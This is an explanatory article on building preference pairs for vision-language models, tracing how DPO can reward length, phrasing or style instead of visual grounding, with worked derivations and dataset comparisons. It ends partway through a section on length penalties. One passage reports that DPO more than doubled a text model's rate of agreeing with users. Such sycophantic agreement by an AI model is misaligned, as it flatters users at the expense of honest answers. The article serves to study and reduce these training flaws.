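# Building preference data that teaches vision-language models to use the image instead of length, style or "yes" bias

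## How a vision-language model learns from pairs of answers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Once a VLM can follow instructions, developers often train it further on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same image and question, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The better answer is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A common reason to train VLMs this way is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support.

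According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, preference training improves faithfulness to the image only to the extent that the feedback separates grounded content from fluent but unsupported answers. If the chosen answers in a dataset also tend to be shorter, open with the same words, or say "yes", training can reward that pattern without improving the model's use of the image.

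### How an image becomes input

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An image has to be converted to the same form. Most VLMs do this with three parts. Developers usually train two of them separately beforehand, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). The first part is a vision encoder, a network that divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector of features for each. The second is a light connector, also called a projector or merger, which converts those features into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The third is the language model itself. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the visual tokens in this design as a prefix to the text.

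In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues used the simplest form of connector for their model LLaVA. It multiplies the image features $Z_v$ by a trainable matrix $W$, and the result, $H_v = W Z_v$, goes into the language model alongside the word vectors. Much of the research on preference data for VLMs uses the successor, LLaVA-1.5. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP vision encoder for 336-by-336-pixel images, a two-layer network in place of the matrix, and the language model Vicuna 1.5.

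Images take up many positions in the sequence. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI team, 2026) describes models for which software cuts a large image into as many as twelve tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. The encoder produces 729 tokens for each tile and for the thumbnail, and a compression step reduces each set to 243. The largest image therefore fills 13 × 243 = 3,159 positions, while the question fills perhaps a dozen.

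That the visual tokens outnumber the words so heavily does not mean that the answer depends on them. A VLM produces its answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the answer and $y_i$ its $i$-th token. Each factor depends on the image, the question and the words already written, and the text alone is often enough for a good guess. A language model asked the colour of a banana will give "yellow" a high probability without a picture. Newer "native" designs, which train one network on images and text from the start, also allow the model to guess from the text. In the version that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, for example, training measures error only on the text tokens.

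### The usual order of training

The DatologyAI team divides the development of a VLM into four phases: pretraining on images with text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Pretraining commonly begins with an alignment step, in which developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector on captioned images. This lets the language model, which was trained only on text, use the visual vectors. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-text pairs for this step. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions by raising the probability of each word of a given good answer. LLaVA used 158,000 such examples, and LLaVA-1.5 used a mixture of 665,000 that developers still reuse, for example in *ViCA* (2026).

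*AMALIA-VL* (Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for every training stage of a recent model built for European Portuguese. The team aligned the connector on 0.5 million captioned images, fine-tuned the whole model on 4.7 million examples and finished with 0.3 million preference pairs. In the last stage, the language model's learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was a twentieth of its fine-tuning value. Preference training is thus a small correction to a model that already answers fluently. It adds rejected responses, which give the model examples of mistakes to move away from, whereas fine-tuning shows it only good answers.

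The order is a convention, and current models depart from it.

- *InternVL3.5* (2025) follows fine-tuning with preference optimization on a fixed dataset and then with reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers.
- Qwen2.5-VL, according to the video survey, used preference pairs after fine-tuning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning for its successor, with human preference as one component of the reward in the last step.
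- In *Apertus 1.5* (2026) the preference stage of the 70-billion-parameter model comes after reinforcement learning, and its pairs contain no images at all.

A preference stage in a VLM's training history is therefore no evidence that anyone gave the model feedback about images.

### Four planes

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, a paper on making wrong answers by editing right ones, print an example small enough to take apart. The image shows four planes, and the question is how many are visible. The chosen response reads "There are four planes visible in the image." Any of three answers could serve as the rejected response:

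- "There are six planes visible in the image", which is the same sentence with another number;
- a longer sentence that counts seven planes in the sky and adds that each leaves a bright white trail;
- "Five planes can be seen in the image", in which both the number and the wording have changed.

Each of the three contains a hallucination, since the image contradicts the count. The chosen response is correct, but that alone does not make it grounded. Visual grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows, and the way to find out is to change the image. A model that answers "four" to this picture, to a picture of two planes and to a blank square has given one correct answer and has not used the image for any of them. (Some papers, the Qwen3-VL report among them, use "grounding" more narrowly, for locating an object in the picture.)

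Models can answer questions about an image without using it. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether cancer had spread to a lymph node, using 129 microscope slides. Each model received a blank image, the whole slide, and the region that a human expert had outlined as diseased. Most of the models gave identical predictions in all three conditions. These were mainly specialist pathology systems, so the rate may not hold for everyday photographs, but accuracy on the slides would not have revealed that the predictions stayed the same without the image.

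In the "six" pair, the two answers differ by one word. A model can learn to favour the right answer by counting the planes, or by making "four" more probable than "six" in similar sentences, whatever the image shows. A single pair can't rule out the second possibility. Across thousands of pairs in which "four" is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, favouring "four" regardless of the image fails about as often as it succeeds.

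In the pair with the white trails, the answers differ in length as well as in the count. A model could therefore choose the right answer without the image, by preferring the shorter answer or the one with less detail. If the planes in the photograph do leave trails, training on this pair also lowers the probability of a true observation along with that of the false count.

Both sentences in the reworded pair are eight words long, but their openings differ. A model that learned to favour sentences beginning "There are" would get the pair right.

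Length and phrasing are shortcut cues in these pairs. A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the preference label in the training data but does not make an answer correct. A model learns very little from one long wrong answer, but it can learn to rely on the cue when wrong answers are longer, or phrased differently, through most of the dataset. Researchers call a rejected response such as the "six" sentence a hard negative because it closely resembles the chosen response but is wrong about the image.

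### From preferences to a loss

To train on pairs, one needs a formula that connects a preference to numbers a computer can adjust. Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $x$ be the input, here the image and the question together. Let $y_w$ be the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one, and $r(x, y)$ the reward, a number for how good answer $y$ is given $x$. The model states that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is

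$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the rewards counts.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this formula to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. A second stage adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy taken before preference training. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores reliably. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the need for both the reward model and the reinforcement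 learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the Bradley-Terry model in a few steps.

Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For any reward, the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

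It takes the reference probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward, more gently when $\beta$ is large. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same $x$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both and cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The calculation needs one quantity for each answer, its log-ratio, which compares the model in training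 with the reference model:

$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely. Finding the parameters then amounts to minimising the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.

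Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer, "four planes", and −3 for the rejected answer, "six planes". The model is now about 7.4 times as likely to give the chosen answer as it was before training, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, which gave a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

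The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the correct answer and −6 for the wrong one would produce the same loss as any other pair in which the correct answer's log-ratio is 5 higher, although the correct answer would then be less likely than it was at the start of training.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\sigma$ of the negative margin. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 in the example and 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly influence it.

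### What the loss leaves out

Rafailov and colleagues worked with text-only models. Wadhawan and colleagues, like others who apply DPO to VLMs, include an image in $x$ and leave the formula unchanged. The derivation still holds, but no term in the formula is specific to the image.

A way of splitting the score that Zhang and colleagues use makes the consequence exact. Call the scaled log-ratio of an answer its implicit reward, and write it as $t(q, y) + g(v, q, y)$. The part $t$ would be the same for any image: it covers length, phrasing and how plausible the answer sounds for such a question. The part $g$ is whatever the image contributes. The margin for a pair is then

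$$\big[t(q, y_w) - t(q, y_l)\big] + \big[g(v, q, y_w) - g(v, q, y_l)\big]$$

and the loss depends on the sum alone. The margin of 0.5 in the planes example could come entirely from the second bracket, in a model that distinguishes four planes from six. It could come entirely from the first, in a model that has learned to favour a sentence form. The loss is 0.47 either way. In the words of Zhang and colleagues about their slides, "the loss can fall without reading the tissue".

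The weighting makes this worse. If a difference in length or wording raises the margin to 3 early in training, the pair keeps less than a tenth of its initial weight. It then does little to improve the part of the margin that depends on the image, even if the model could also have learned something visual from the pair.

The problem also occurs in models that don't process images. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B, a text-only model, agreed with what a user had said. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

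A preference label records which answer is better but not why. The DPO loss doesn't add the reason, so the model has to learn it from the pairs, which requires that nothing in the text alone predicts the label. In the planes example, this means rejecting the "six" sentence and not the one about white trails, and including enough other photographs for which the chosen answer contains "six".

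## Where preference pairs come from and which cues each source leaves

The two answers in a preference pair usually differ in more than their accuracy. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, a paper on human corrections of model answers, write the difference $Y$ between a chosen and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people prefer, such as a correct count of planes. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, or shortcut cue, such as a word that happens to be more common in chosen answers. $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. Random variation slows learning because the model needs more pairs to average it out, but unlike a shallow bias, it does not favour either side. How much of each a dataset contains depends largely on how its makers obtained the two answers and who or what chose between them.

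### People rank or correct the answers

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000 to train LLaVA-RLHF. They took conversations held out from fine-tuning and sampled new versions of the last answer from their fine-tuned model. Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation and two answers, and chose the answer with fewer hallucinations. If the answers tied on hallucinations, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less incorrect one.

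Both answers come from one model, so differences between authors can't reveal the label. Length still can through the question about helpfulness, because the more helpful of two answers without obvious errors is often the more detailed one. Sun and colleagues noticed that models trained with human feedback became more verbose, and that verbose answers tended to contain more hallucinations. In one of their examples, LLaVA is asked where a photograph was taken and replies that it was taken at an airport. LLaVA-RLHF answers the same question with three sentences that place the scene in the baggage claim area of a particular Houston airport, although the reference answer, based on a slogan on the wall, is only "an airport in Houston".

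The labels may not be the only cause, because the reward model also sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues responded by penalizing the number of tokens during reinforcement learning. This changes the reward but not the comparisons, so anyone who reuses the 10,000 pairs without the penalty also inherits their length cue.

Ranking two long answers is difficult when each has its own mistakes, so Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead. The annotators replaced the wrong segments in answers that a VLM called Muffin gave to about 1,400 prompts. Each original answer became the rejected response and its corrected version the chosen one. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

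Yu and colleagues argue that this procedure excludes both variation in phrasing and shallow bias. Their argument about phrasing is sound, since the two answers are identical outside the corrected segments. Their argument about bias is weaker, because Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a study of reward models, that the chosen answer was longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. An accurate phrase probably often needs more words than the error it replaces.

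This count is limited because it treats a one-word difference the same as a thirty-word difference. It may also cover more than the original pairs, because *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists RLHF-V with 5,700 samples.

Projects under the heading of human feedback continued in 2025. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), another survey, lists one called MM-RLHF.

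### A stronger model rates the answers

Human labels are expensive, so other teams had a stronger model rate the answers. The largest early example is VLFeedback, a dataset that first appeared in December 2023 with *Silkie* (2023). *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports 82,400 instructions and 399,400 preference pairs. For each instruction, at least four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve each wrote an answer. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating became the chosen response, and the team discarded ties. This cost $0.004 per instruction, about one forty-fifth as much as human annotation.

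Averaging the three ratings can let a less faithful answer win. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first wins by 4.33 to 4, although it describes the image less accurately. The ratings also may not be independent. Helpfulness and faithfulness scores had nearly the same distribution, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that how helpful an answer seemed influenced the judgment of its faithfulness.

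A second cue comes from the pool of models that wrote the answers. GPT-4V was one of the twelve, so it also rated its own answers. These averaged 4.70 out of 5, against 3.95 for the next best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 2.35 for the weakest. GPT-4V may deserve much of that lead, but its writing style now predicts which answer is preferred, so a model can satisfy many of these pairs by sounding more like GPT-4V.

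Li, Xie and colleagues tested such cues on their own by building two cruder datasets from the same answers. One always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen, and the other always marked the longest. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on each version. Its perception score on the MME benchmark was 1,439 before training. The score fell to 1,210 with GPT-4V's answers as chosen and to 1,334 with the longest, but rose to 1,540 with pairs based on the actual ratings. The ratings therefore contain information that neither rule captures. They can still be partly biased towards GPT-4V's answers and longer ones, and the paper warns that GPT-4V may favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses".

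GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. This supports using it as a cheap substitute for human annotators, but it does not rule out a length cue, because both may favor longer answers.

### A model rewrites one answer into the other

Another approach creates the second answer in a pair by changing factual claims in the first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, built a dataset this way for their method HA-DPO. A VLM described each of 2,000 images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed human annotations of objects, attributes and relations. GPT-4 then compared each description with the annotations, but not with the image, and corrected apparent errors.

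At this point the rejected description was in the VLM's own words, while the chosen one had passed through GPT-4, so a model could tell them apart by style. Zhao and colleagues noticed this, and a model trained on such pairs eventually repeated the same word or sentence. They then had GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions so that their styles would match. Three rounds of rewriting produced 6,000 accurate and 6,000 inaccurate descriptions. Question-and-answer pairs derived from these brought the dataset to about 16,000 pairs.

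Rewriting doesn't repair errors in the annotations. If the VLM mentions a real object that no annotator listed, GPT-4 may remove it. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments on 20 images when using it to evaluate finished models. About 11% of the sentences it flagged as hallucinations were correct when it had only the Visual Genome annotations, compared with about 2% when people supplied additional facts about each image. If the training pairs have a similar error rate, some chosen answers differ from the rejected ones by leaving out something true.

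POVID works in the opposite direction, starting from a correct answer and adding errors. According to *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), GPT-4V inserts plausible hallucinations into the correct answer, and a second step distorts the image with noise to provoke hallucinations from the model itself. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the chosen response is the reference answer from existing instruction data, and the loss compares its log-ratio with a weighted sum of the log-ratios for the answer with inserted errors and the answer to the noisy image.

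Inserting errors tends to add text. To add a dog that is not in the picture, GPT-4V has to write something about a dog. Li, Wen and colleagues found that POVID's rejected answers often contain descriptions unrelated to the question, and that reward models learned to treat such descriptions as a sign of a bad answer. When they slightly reworded one pair, the reward model no longer scored the correct answer higher.

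### The model's own answers, ranked or merged

By 2024, several methods used answers from the model to be trained. Wadhawan and colleagues, whose own method, VaPR, minimally edits a correct answer, compare three of them. In SIMA, the model generates one answer by always picking the most probable next word and another by random sampling, then judges the two itself. CSR and RLAIF-V score candidate answers in several steps. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CSR as improving the model over repeated rounds with rewards the model generates itself.

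When a model grades its own answers to build pairs, the pairs contain mistakes it actually makes. Errors written by GPT-4V may not resemble those mistakes. But a model that miscounts the planes in an image when it answers will probably miscount them again when it grades, and the label then depends on its other preferences.

Wadhawan and colleagues also found that 20% of SIMA's pairs were duplicates. A pair of identical answers contains no cue, but the model can't learn anything from it.

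A method from August 2025 selects more deliberately. In *M3PO*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) sample 32 answers to each question from the base model. An external scorer, which the paper identifies only by examples such as CLIP combined with GPT-4V, gives each answer $y$ a score $m(y)$ for its fit to the image and the instruction. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response $y_w$. The rejected response is the candidate $y_j$ with the highest value of

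$$S(y_j) = \big[m(y_w) - m(y_j)\big] - \alpha \max\big(0,\ \log P(y_w) - \log P(y_j) - \delta\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the base model gives to an answer, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are settings. The first term favours candidates that are much worse than the chosen response. The second subtracts a penalty if the model considers the candidate much less likely than the chosen response. What remains is an answer that the model gives readily although it is wrong.

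The penalty also depends on length, because each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 0.9 and a log-probability of −20, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 5$. A short wrong answer with a score of 0.4 and a log-probability of −22 has a score gap of 0.5 and no penalty. A long wrong answer with a score of 0.3 and a log-probability of −60 has a gap of 0.6, which a penalty of 0.35 reduces to 0.25. The rule therefore selects the short answer as the rejected response, even though the long one has a lower score. The choice of $y_w$ involves no such penalty, so M3PO pairs may lean towards longer chosen answers unless the external scorer favours short ones.

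In a method from October 2025, Chen and colleagues merge answers rather than ranking them. They alter the image in several ways and have the model answer the same question about each version. They then give the model all of these answers and ask for a "comprehensive fusion". The merged answer becomes the chosen response, and the model's plain answer to the original image becomes the rejected one. In their printed example, the merged answer includes a red traffic light and a billboard that the plain answer left out.

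No step checks the details in the merged text, so a hallucination in one of the answers can pass into it, although details that show up in several versions of an image may well be real. Some alterations also change what the image shows. Yu and colleagues had stopped cropping images at random in training because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. The request for a comprehensive answer probably also adds a length cue, since it applies only to the chosen side. Chen and colleagues use these pairs to train a small reward model that guides a larger VLM while it writes, so the reward model would pass on any preference for fuller answers to the VLM.

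### How far apart the two answers are

Wadhawan and colleagues measured five datasets in the same way. The length gap is the difference in tokens between the two answers, regardless of which is longer. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other.

The sentences about the four planes show how edit distance and length gap differ. Replacing "four" with "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image" gives an edit distance of 1 and a length gap of 0. The reworded answer, "Five planes can be seen in the image", also has eight words, so the length gap is still 0, but the edit distance is 5. The answer about white trails has 18 words, so the length gap is 10 and the edit distance is 11.

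The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the average difference, counting pairs with a longer chosen answer as positive and the others as negative.

| Dataset | Average length gap (tokens) | Edit distance (words) | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer | Chosen minus rejected (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 3 | 6 | 21% of pairs, by 10 tokens | 79%, by 1 | +1 |
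| HA-DPO | 18 | 49 | 41%, by 15 | 59%, by 20 | −6 |
| POVID | 16 | 30 | 24%, by 27 | 76%, by 13 | −3 |
| RLAIF-V | 15 | 62 | 45%, by 17 | 55%, by 14 | 0 |
| CSR | 27 | 97 | 38%, by 23 | 62%, by 29 | −9 |

The edit distances largely follow how the pairs were built. They are smallest in VaPR and POVID, where one answer is an edited copy of the other, and largest in RLAIF-V and CSR, where the model wrote the two answers separately. HA-DPO, whose pairs began as edits before GPT-4 rephrased both answers, falls in between. Longer answers also leave more room for edits, and the distances are not adjusted for length.

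A pair can have a large edit distance without containing a shortcut cue, because edit distance counts all three parts of the difference that Yu and colleagues distinguish: the correction, any bias and harmless variation in wording. HA-DPO's edit distance of 49 may be mostly harmless variation if the rewriting worked as intended. Similarly, a large difference in length is not always a cue. In RLAIF-V the two answers typically differ by 15 tokens, but the differences almost cancel out across pairs, and always picking the shorter answer would be right for only 55% of them. In POVID the typical difference is about the same, but the same rule would be right for 76%.

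VaPR has the smallest average length gap but the most lopsided shares. The rejected answer is longer in 79% of its pairs, usually by a single token. The shares add up to 100% in every dataset, so pairs of equal length must have been either left out or counted in one of the shares, which could matter a great deal for VaPR. If they were counted with the longer rejected answers, the 79% is weak evidence of a length cue. Otherwise, length identifies the right answer more reliably in VaPR than in the other datasets, even though their length differences are larger. An average gap close to zero therefore doesn't rule out a length cue.

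### Which answer is longer

Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. The length cue therefore favours short answers in POVID and long ones in the other two datasets. Wadhawan and colleagues also found that POVID favours short answers, though they give a lower figure of 24%, perhaps because they treated ties or split text into tokens differently.

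The datasets would therefore teach opposite habits. A model that learns from POVID to prefer the shorter answer will write less and make fewer statements, so fewer of its answers will contain a hallucination, even if it reads images no better. A benchmark that counts the answers with at least one hallucination would show this as an improvement. But the model would also leave out more of what is in the picture, including things that are plainly visible.

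A model that learns from RLHF-V or VLFeedback to prefer the longer answer will add detail, some from the image and some from what usually accompanies such scenes in text. Evaluators who like thorough answers may rate these answers higher even though they contain more false statements. This pattern led Sun and colleagues to penalise length.

Mixing datasets can hide both cues. In a mixture with equal numbers of POVID and RLHF-V pairs, the chosen answer would be longer in 49.7% of cases, which looks balanced. But if the questions or phrasing show which dataset a pair comes from, a model can still learn to prefer short answers to one kind of question and long answers to the other. Checking for a length cue therefore requires separate counts for each source and type of question.

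Even balancing length exactly would leave other cues in place. Li, Wen and colleagues removed pairs from their test sets until the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the rejected answer was. Reward models that never received the image became only slightly less accurate.

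## How preference training picks up length and style

A length difference between chosen and rejected answers matters only if training responds to it. DPO does, partly because of its arithmetic. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio $h(y)$, which compares the model in training with the reference model, is a sum with one term for each token:

$$h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

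Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. Each log-ratio is then $\varepsilon |y|$, and the margin in the DPO loss becomes

$$\beta\,\varepsilon\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value Wadhawan and colleagues used for VaPR, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which makes each token about 5% more probable. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin is 0.1, which is a fifth of the margin in the earlier planes example and comes entirely from length. With a gap of one token, the margin is only 0.005.

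The calculation assumes that every token shifts equally. In a real run, "four" may shift far more than "the", and tokens in one answer may shift more than tokens in the other. The shift can also be negative. When chosen answers are mostly shorter, training can lower the loss by making all tokens less probable, because the longer rejected answer then loses more.

At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so how strongly training pushes $\varepsilon$ depends on the average of chosen length minus rejected length. Among the five datasets in the table above, this average runs from −9 tokens for CSR to +1 for VaPR. Many of VaPR's rejected answers are one token longer than the chosen ones, but they have little effect on $\varepsilon$ because the average difference is so small. They could still matter if the extra token is often the same word, since training can change the probability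 of one particular word much more than the probability of all words at once.

### Small differences that training enlarges

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how a text-only model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, responds to a small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training with the preference reversed lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and training with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

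Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average to 4.4 headings, because the model learned to imitate answers with fewer headings than its own. DPO instead moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far past any example in the data. Geng and colleagues see this as an advantage, because two weak answers can improve a stronger model if one is better than the other. But DPO can also amplify a difference that nobody intended.

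In that experiment the number of headings decided every label. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested a cue that had to compete with quality. Every answer in a text dataset ended with a signature, and sixty simulated annotators voted based on both the answer's quality and the kind of name in the signature. The model initially signed with each kind of name equally often, but after DPO it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

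The most direct evidence on length comes from Lu, Li and colleagues' *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024). They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a text preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first set and always shorter in the second. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after training on the longer chosen answers and 40.6 after training on the shorter ones. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, training on the shorter ones lowered the score from 37.2 to 6.0.

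Pairs in which the shorter answer wins may also involve different questions or smaller differences in quality. Lu and colleagues tested how much the loss itself contributed by training on the same pairs with SamPO, their version of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens. The average was 49.7 with SamPO, so most of the collapse came from how DPO handles length.

POVID's chosen answers are also mostly shorter than the rejected ones, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B did not collapse when Wadhawan and colleagues trained it on that dataset. One likely reason is that the chosen answer is longer in about a quarter of the pairs, by 27 tokens on average, which offsets much of the pressure toward shorter answers from the other pairs.

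### Reward accuracy on POVID, SIMA and VaPR

Wadhawan and colleagues also compared how training proceeds on different vision-language datasets. They grouped the terms of the DPO loss by model instead of by answer:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

$\Delta_\theta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs for which $\Delta_\theta$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, meaning that training has made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

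The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 17,000 POVID pairs, 10,000 VaPR pairs and 10,000 pairs they built with SIMA's method, using the same settings and number of steps each time.

- On POVID, the reference gap was larger than on VaPR, and reward accuracy quickly reached 1.
- On the SIMA pairs, the average reference gap was close to zero, about 20% of the pairs were duplicates, and reward accuracy was about 50%.
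- On VaPR, reward accuracy rose gradually and did not reach 1.

Duplicate pairs lower SIMA's accuracy because their two gaps are always equal, so they never count as correct under this definition. All the correct cases must therefore come from the remaining 80% of pairs, and the model ordered only about 62% of those correctly. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that a reference gap of zero removes the reference model's steadying influence. This seems doubtful, because the margin starts at zero for every pair, whatever its reference gap. Near-identical answers with unreliable labels would be enough to explain the low accuracy.

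They suggest that the model trained on POVID may have relied on length and style. The fast rise fits this, but the pairs could also be easy because the model already reads the image fairly well and gives false statements a low probability, which increases the reference gap. Longer rejected answers also increase the gap, without any use of the image, because each additional token tends to lower an answer's log-probability.

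Length can't explain all of the accuracy on POVID. Always preferring the shorter answer would be right for 76% of its pairs (90% of pairs with answers of up to 100 tokens and 54% of pairs with longer answers). Wording, content or memorised pairs must explain the rest. The same rule would be right for 79% of VaPR pairs, yet accuracy rose slowly there. However, a length difference of one token adds very little to the margin.

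Benchmark results don't settle the matter either. NaturalBench pairs each question with two similar images that require different answers, so a model that ignores the image does badly. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 12.7 before preference training, 13.2 after POVID and 14.0 after VaPR. POVID didn't lower the score, but it helped less than VaPR did. The POVID and VaPR datasets contain different questions, which could explain part of the difference.

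In a text-only experiment, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They had just two models answer the same questions again and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The two-model data gave substantially higher reward accuracy than the original data but worse benchmark results. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points on average from the original data and lost 0.1 from the two-model data, averaged over several pairs of models. A classifier using only style features could also tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

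This supports the suspicion about POVID, since style can produce high reward accuracy. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of style, because the judge's rankings may also have been more accurate than a rule based on model size. A more direct test for POVID would be to recompute reward accuracy with the images removed. If it stayed close to 1, the text alone would be enough to order the pairs.

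### Taking length out of the loss

One way to reduce the effect of length is a penalty. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term to the DPO margin, in a method that later papers call R-DPO:

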